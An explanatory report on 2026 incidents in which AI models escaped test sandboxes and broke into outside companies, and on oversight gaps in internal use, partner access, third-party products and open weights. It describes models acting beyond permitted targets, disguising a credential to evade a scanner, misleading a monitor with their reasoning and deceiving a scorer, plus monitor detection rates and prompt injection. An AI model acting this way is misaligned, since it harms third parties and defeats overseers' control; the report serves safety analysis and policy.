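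The result is fairly reassuring, because a search on this scale should find most cases that resemble the known ones, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead a Claude-based monitor.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, so the detailed evidence about the incidents still comes from Anthropic.

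### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told they were offline and asked to hack something, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real company.

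By September the company had changed its mind and thought the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favoured evidence that let them continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Most of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers took the record of an incident, changed something the model had seen, and ran the model again from that point to see whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones, it should have stopped when given better evidence that they were real.

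Recognizing that the internet might be real mostly didn't stop Mythos 5 from acting outside the sandbox. The researchers reran the test from the moment just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

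In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of evidence on its own. They judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model had clearly said so in its reasoning during the incident only about 1% of the time. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the model in the incident had been told that it was offline. But the resampling results are harder to explain that way, because the model often carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real.

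The researchers also reran the internal model that had stopped by itself, starting from the moment it recognised the company. It backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. Either way, the company had been lucky, and one good outcome was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

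Opus 4.7, by contrast, seems to have assumed it had permission without checking. It already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified reruns, about 23% when the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access wasn't permitted, and none when the instruction came from the operator.

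### Were these ordinary security lapses?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that a misconfiguration caused Anthropic's incidents, not a decision by a model to break out. There is a good case for this. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models used an open connection, pursued only the assigned exercise, and didn't try to hide what they had done. Someone who holds this view could reasonably conclude that checking network settings is more urgent than studying a model's beliefs.

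But models behaved very differently with the same network open. Anthropic placed several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always did. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models were continuing another model's run, and Opus 5 almost never held back at a similar point in the internal model's run. Still, operational causes alone can't explain such large differences.

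Anthropic also traces part of the problem to a training choice. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and its slightly worse safety results were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

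The security explanation is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents had to find and exploit unknown flaws. But ordinary lapses contributed there too. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, and restarted hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. An automated auditor ran it and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

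These rates are probably higher than in ordinary hacking tests because the auditor was trying to elicit harmful behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded, correctly, that the environment was fake. But the real incidents showed that models can mistake a real environment for a simulation, so a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation could still cause real harm.

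The results don't show steady progress either. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than those of the newest models. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking. The clearest finding is that Mythos 5 was unusually bad at this exercise.

A second set of simulations gave models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer here too. The problem therefore occurs outside hacking exercises and in more than one model.

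In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company. Researchers also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat at, and that version attacked the company in 38% of runs. Anthropic concludes that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead a model to take a long series of potentially harmful actions to finish a task.

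### Which monitors would have caught the incidents?

Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The percentages are the share of actions that each monitor would have blocked or flagged. The figure for Opus 4.7 in the last row covers only that model's attack.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
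| Classifier that checks an agent's actions in the Claude Code product | 66%, probably stopped | 7%, mostly missed | 55%, probably stopped |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1%, probably missed | Caught | About 50%, caught |

The cyber classifiers did best, but they would have blocked the exercise almost as soon as they processed the instructions. Testers can't measure hacking ability with a filter that stops all hacking, so they need a monitor that permits attacks on the assigned target and blocks all others, which is harder to build. Anthropic says its new blocking monitor, designed to detect sandbox escapes, reliably catches behaviour like this, but gives no detection rate.

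The third monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. In the internal model's incident, the reasoning helped, because the monitor caught the harm only when the model wrote about it. A developer would do better to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't.

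OpenAI's tests are also encouraging. It says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often when they ran with the standing instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. But both companies tested safeguards on incidents they already understood, so the results show that the safeguards can catch a repeat but are much weaker evidence that they would catch an attack that takes a different form.

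### Did anyone have to report them?

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. That notification may be the only report about these incidents that a regulator received through a legal channel, but it is less clear that the Act required it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's duties concern models offered in the EU, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. The case for reporting is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role.

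If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI's public announcement came within it, two days after the decisive alert. Anthropic's came six days after it found its first three incidents, though it could have told the Commission privately before then. Either way, the AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August.

California's law probably didn't cover Anthropic's incidents, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. It more plausibly covers OpenAI's case. The law includes some deception of a developer even when no one is harmed, and OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer in a test that wasn't designed to provoke deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it's debatable whether it did. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed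 one.

A proposed federal law would leave the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain severe events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during structured testing, so the developer wouldn't have had to report it. The bill was drafted before the attack became public, which may explain the exemption, but lawmakers would need to remove the exemption to cover incidents like these.

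Even a 24-hour deadline, if it ran from discovery, would have given regulators no warning of Anthropic's January incident until August.

### What has changed since

OpenAI shut down the internal research model and restricted access to its weights. It removed the shared software service from the environment where agents run, and now puts high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't open a path to the internet. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the genuine alert in June should have led staff to pause the test.

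Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that runs such tests to commit to new practices. Testers should:

- keep the sandbox offline by default and verify this before each test
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
- confirm that the task has a solution
- state which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment
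- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds

The evidence is strongest for checking that tasks are solvable. Impossible tasks prompted most of the agents' discussions at OpenAI, and at least two of Anthropic's incidents began after the assigned target became unreachable. When Anthropic's researchers reran the internal model and let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. This option is easy to add, and testers could offer it even where they can't be sure that every task works.

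Clearer instructions will probably help less. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. Mythos 5's original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction at the beginning might have had little influence by the end. The simulated hacking exercise also stated its limits, yet the newest models did something severely harmful in about a third of runs.

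Tests that need internet access remain difficult. Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned targets. The UK AI Security Institute avoided the danger in its later test of GPT-6 Astra by having another model simulate the entire environment. But a simulation makes it harder to tell whether a model would do the same to a real target. Developers still need some realistic tests, and the new blocking monitors will have to work during them, when a mistake can harm outsiders.

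## Where do models run without all three layers?

Models run without some of the usual protection inside the companies that build them, at selected partners, and in other firms' products. Outsiders can check very little of a developer's internal use. Partners who defend computer systems get models with fewer filters, because the ordinary filters block much of their work. In another firm's product, the developer's safeguards are usually on, but they can't separate the actions that firm has authorised from those it hasn't. Models also run with the safeguards off in some tests, such as those that led to the 2026 break-ins.

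| Setting | Developer-side security | Built-in constraints | External oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Present, but the users and agents are already inside | Trained constraints in most models, filters only where the company applies them | Confidential summaries for officials, and whatever the company shows evaluators |
| Partners doing defensive work | Depends partly on the partner's own security | Cyber filters reduced or absent on purpose | Little beyond the developer's own vetting |
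| Other firms' products | Protects the weights, but the deployer controls the agent's tools and accounts | Usually present, but not matched to the deployer's rules | EU duties for high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 |

### Why companies use models before releasing them

Developers need time to test a model before they sell it, and the model is often useful to them before the tests are finished. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Anthropic says its staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work.

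Companies may also have a competitive reason to keep a model internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that a company whose models speed up its research will get further ahead, and may then prefer not to share its best models with competitors. METR's finding that AI is probably accelerating Anthropic's research makes this more plausible. So far, competition for customers seems to be a stronger reason to release models, since the leading companies keep releasing strong ones. But OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

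Some internal models lack the usual trained constraints. Attack Surface AI describes "helpful-only" versions, which have no built-in safeguards and let testers measure what a model could do. Researchers also train "model organisms" to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. A company may never fully evaluate models like these because it doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's safety policy requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest danger level, but an internal model could be riskier than any model on sale and still fall below that level.

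Mistakes inside a developer can also spread. Internal agents may have access to training code, safety tests and the weights, so a faulty or sabotaged change could affect the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use is upstream of the products a company later sells.

### How developers watch their own use

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed automated reviews of how staff used Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, and general security monitoring. It also relied on employees noticing odd behaviour as they worked. The automated reviews happen after the agent has acted. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended these reviews to most other internal use of frontier agents, and its most autonomous agents ran either in a sandbox or with a classifier checking their actions. The company was still building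 controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

A developer can monitor one system closely and overlook another. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports, citing an OpenAI employee, that the company carefully monitored what agents did internally through Codex but ran models under test on a separate system with no monitoring by default. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tests.

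Anthropic found that conversations on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers had run without the filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that there were 133 million such conversations. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February risk report hadn't considered these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

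### The internal model that left its sandbox

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that had got out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company designed the model to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one test, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then published its method.

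OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was fairly harmless, but it revealed a research insight, and developers usually expect leaks of that kind to come from people.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored its work. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. The model told the user what it was doing and why. On its own, each step could have looked acceptable, which is a problem for any filter that judges one action at a time.

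OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. They missed a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, and whether it was minor depends on what else was running on that machine.

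The episode supports OpenAI's argument for starting with limited, monitored access, because its existing tests hadn't revealed the behaviour. It also shows how much a developer can decide alone. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account. It reported no serious circumvention after restoring access, but only for this deployment. On the day it published the account, it also discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

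### A false tip to the police

An internal model can cause trouble outside the company without being powerful or escaping from anything. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

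The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. They found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

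Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's recent cases into four kinds. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed over the summer.

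Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence: Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip well, because nothing seems to have blocked the model. It had been told to make up tasks and perform them on live websites, and sending a tip was an obvious task on that page. Better training might have stopped it, and Anthropic is changing its training, but removing the web connection is more dependable. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

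### Does any law cover internal use?

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They concluded that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, although in most cases "deploy" could be read to include it. Later that year, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both addressed internal use directly. Booth wrote in July 2026 that no laws governed the security of internal deployments, but that claim would have been more accurate in April 2025.

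The claim is wrong as of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a safety framework that addresses internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model will get around its overseers. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

Booth is right in a narrower sense, because the law sets no minimum standard for that security. California also requires a public report on a new model only when the developer "deploys" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no such report. Officials get only the confidential summaries, which the developer normally sends every three months but can send on another "reasonable schedule".

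The sandbox escape at OpenAI probably wasn't a reportable incident under California law. It injured nobody, so only the clause about deceiving the developer could apply. The model did disguise a credential to get past a control, but it told the user, and it would be hard to argue that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the narrower final version.

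The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Delaney and colleagues note that it counts a developer's own activity as "use" of a model. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

However, the Code is a way to comply with the AI Act, and it isn't clear that the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this as an open question. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to systems a company "puts into service", which could include using them internally. The Act might also apply if people in the EU use the system's output. One argument against coverage is that the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research,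 as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market.

A developer could argue that using one model to build the next is research, which the rules exempt. Kwon and Casper consider the blurred line between research and deployment a structural gap in those rules. The developer's argument seems reasonable for a model that a few scientists study in a laboratory, but much weaker for one that writes a company's code every day.

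Even where a law applies, outsiders may not learn much from it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use developers must disclose. The public therefore has no regular way to learn how long agents work without a person steering them, or what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Anthropic says, however, that it will give some external reviewers the redacted parts of its risk reports and ask whether the redactions are appropriate.

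### Partners who get fewer safeguards

Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A filter that blocks people from writing attacks can therefore also stop a defender from checking whether a flaw is dangerous, so developers give selected organisations a less restricted model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing. Delaney and colleagues report that the company decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, which would help people attack major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI offers vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

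The two companies loosen different safeguards. Anthropic gives its partners Mythos 5 without the attached cyber filters. OpenAI changed the model itself, training GPT-5.4-Cyber to have fewer restrictions and more hacking ability, according to Attack Surface AI. GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced three weeks later, is also more permissive, but OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable than the standard model. The companies' different approaches could matter if someone stole the weights, because Mythos 5 would still have its trained constraints until the thief removed them, while GPT-5.4-Cyber would start with weaker ones.

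Vetting is the main condition for access. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic also urged Glasswing partners not to run Mythos Preview unmonitored. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to follow practices that cover cyber tests, but not everything a partner might do with a model. At the end of August, more than two months after introducing Mythos 5, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to it. Its contracts may already have included some of the same requirements.

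The developer does most of the checking. It chooses the partners and can cut off their access. Under SB 53, giving a frontier model to partners for their own use counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. Giving it to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count. The law doesn't require anyone to inspect what the partner does with the model in either case.

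Each partner also adds people and computers that the developer doesn't manage. If 50 partners each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The risk is real, since a group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on launch day.

Some evidence suggests that the restricted access has limited misuse. In the cases that Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes from December 2025 to August 2026, the abusers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could include only misuse it had detected. The benefit to defenders is clearer, because if developers kept these models from everyone, the people who repair widely used software would have to work with weaker tools while criminals looked for ways around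 other models' safeguards.

### What a model can't know about another firm

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually also gets the model's trained constraints and the developer's filters. Those safeguards can stop the model from helping with a weapon, but they don't include the company's own rules about who may do what.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service, and someone asks it to refund £400. Whether the agent should do so depends on who is asking, how much that person may refund, and whether a manager has approved it. These facts are in the shop's records, but the model has only the text it is given. The shop can put its rules in the standing instructions, but if someone types that they are a manager, the model can't verify it.

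The text may also come from an attacker. Agents read emails, documents and web pages that may contain instructions meant to hijack them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model can't reliably separate the material it is reading from the orders it should follow. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could have let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

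The developer can't fill this gap alone. When a deployer rents a model over the internet, the requests and answers pass through computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and this traffic can be enough to spot a criminal group. But it doesn't include the shop's refund policy or show what happened in its payment system afterwards, so an authorised refund and an unauthorised one could look identical.

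### Permissions, identity and logs

The deployer can enforce its rules with ordinary software outside the model. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, limiting what its login credentials can do, and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter. In the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The agent has its own account, so the shop can tell its actions from an employee's.
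2. When an employee gives it a task, it receives a temporary credential that works only for refunds.
3. The payment system compares each refund with the agent's limit and the employee's limit, and applies the lower one.
4. A larger refund waits until a manager approves it.
5. A log that the agent can't edit records who asked, what the agent tried to do, and what the system allowed.

The third step prevents a common mistake that security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. An agent that serves a whole department often has more permissions than any one of its users, so a junior employee could get it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves.

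These checks don't depend on the model's judgement. If a malicious email hijacks the agent, the agent still can't refund more than the limit. But someone has to choose the right limits. With a cap of £100 per refund and no daily limit, a hijacked agent could make 1,000 refunds and cost the shop £100,000. OpenAI had a similar problem with its internal model, whose steps could each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would have approved.

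Strict permissions also slow work down, because every approval interrupts someone. A firm that bought an agent to save work may be tempted to give it broad access instead. The main protection left is then the log, which only helps after the agent has acted.

### When thieves hijack a company's own tool

Suppose thieves hijack an AI tool inside a cryptocurrency exchange and use it to order a large transfer. They might gain control of the tool by old methods, such as a sham job interview that tricks an employee into revealing a password.

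Such a theft would be weak evidence that AI had made the thieves more capable, because the tool would belong to the exchange and the other steps wouldn't need AI. But the theft could still be impossible without the tool.

The model's developer would have difficulty preventing the theft, because a command from a thief who controls a legitimate tool can look just like one from the tool's owner. Narrow permissions and a second person's approval for large transfers are better defences, and they also work against a hijacked employee account.

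### Rules for deployers

The EU's AI Act will make some of these protections compulsory. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring, will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. They probably wouldn't cover an internal tool at a cryptocurrency exchange, because the Act's list of high-risk uses focuses on people's safety and fundamental rights.

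Some rules for AI products have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and authorities can now act against banned practices such as harmful manipulation. The AI Office enforces these rules when one company makes both the model and the product. If a firm builds its product on another company's model, national authorities are usually responsible, and the European Commission says effective enforcement will depend on member states giving them enough resources. The firm can also confidentially report the model's developer to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the Act's rules.

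## What control remains once a model is copied or published?

Once someone else has a model's weights, the developer can't restrict, repair or recall that copy. The developer's filters no longer apply, and the new holder can train away the refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during training is harder to undo, but the only developer to publish results with and without this step for a leading open-weight model found that it reduced such knowledge only modestly. Governments can still act against companies that host the model and people who misuse it.

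A developer can also lose a model's abilities while its weights stay safe, if a competitor trains another model on its answers.

### Theft, distillation and publication

A thief copies the weights in secret. A competitor using distillation collects a stronger model's answers through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on them, without ever getting the weights. A developer that publishes an open-weight model makes the weights available to everyone.

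| | What the other party gets | Developer-side security | Built-in constraints | External oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights | None over that copy | No filters; trained constraints only until the thief removes them | Prosecution or sanctions, if anyone notices the theft and identifies the thief |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, in a different model | Can still detect suspicious customers and close their accounts | The original's filters limit which answers the competitor can collect | Trade penalties, and any laws that cover the new model's developer |
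| Publication | The weights | None over published copies | Filters only where a host adds them; trained constraints only until a user removes them | Duties on the developer before release, then on hosts, computing providers and users |

A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and leave dangerous material out of its training data. Theft gives the developer no such chance, and the thief takes whichever version is within reach, which could be a base model that has not been trained to refuse requests.

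Thieves can also take the ideas behind a model, which come with no constraints. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Why most safeguards don't survive

Someone who has the weights can run the model without its attached safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, and that a developer permanently gives up this control when it publishes the model.

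Training away a model's refusals costs far less than building the model did, because the knowledge behind the refused answers is still in the model. UK AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

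K3 averaged 17 steps, well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure what they could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the filters on, so the difference in ability overstates how much safer K3 was in practice.

A developer also can't repair copies that other people hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. When OpenAI's internal model escaped its sandbox, the company paused it, retrained it and added a monitor. Moonshot can do the same for its own service and its next model, but everyone who has already downloaded K3 can keep running it unchanged.

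### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data survives publication better than refusals do, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they retrained filtered models on 300 million tokens of biology text. That is a good result against an amateur, but a company or a state could easily pay for this much retraining. The models had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours. Retraining a model a hundred times larger on the same text would take about 900 chip-hours, which a small company could afford. Finding 300 million tokens of good specialist text might be harder than paying for the chips.

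Researchers have also tried to make the weights harder to retrain. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. But the developer can simulate only the attacks it thinks of, and an attacker can use different data, a different method or more training. UK AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of an open-weight model, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

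### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative recent attempt to limit a strong model's hacking ability before publication is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company announced in October 2026 and published as open weights on 4 November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

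Moonshot then compared the two versions on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81%. Constantin puts the earlier K3's score at 33.3%. The version without the removal scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

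The small effect has two likely causes. First, hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is in specialist texts that a filter can find. Second, the removal came late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it started with anything K3 had already learned about hacking.

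Outside tests since then suggest that a lot of ability remains. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on these networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users, is one of the models that broke into real companies' systems during tests.

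According to Maier, Moonshot argues in its defence that open weights shouldn't push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable principle for deciding when to publish, but it compares only the models' abilities. The public versions of the leading closed models have filters against hacking, which a private copy of K3.1 Pro lacks.

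Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done. But the comparison covers the model as released, so it can't show whether the 9.5-point gap would remain after retraining. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because they could use a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Moonshot reports scored 85.7% on the same test.

### Copying a model through its answers

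In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

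The student model doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs computing power. It doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards either. A collection of useful answers contains few refusals, so the developer of a model trained on it has to add limits separately.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory covers activity since late 2024, names six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and lists the models each one targeted (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier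 AI Models*, 2026). They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, the Associated Press (2026) reported when China objected the next day.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies allege the firms routed millions of requests through different accounts and platforms. Spreading requests this way makes distillation hard to stop with developer-side security. If a company spread five million requests over 10,000 accounts, each account would send only 500, well within what an ordinary customer might send. Staff would have to notice that the accounts were working together. A project that needs only 5,000 answers would be even harder to spot.

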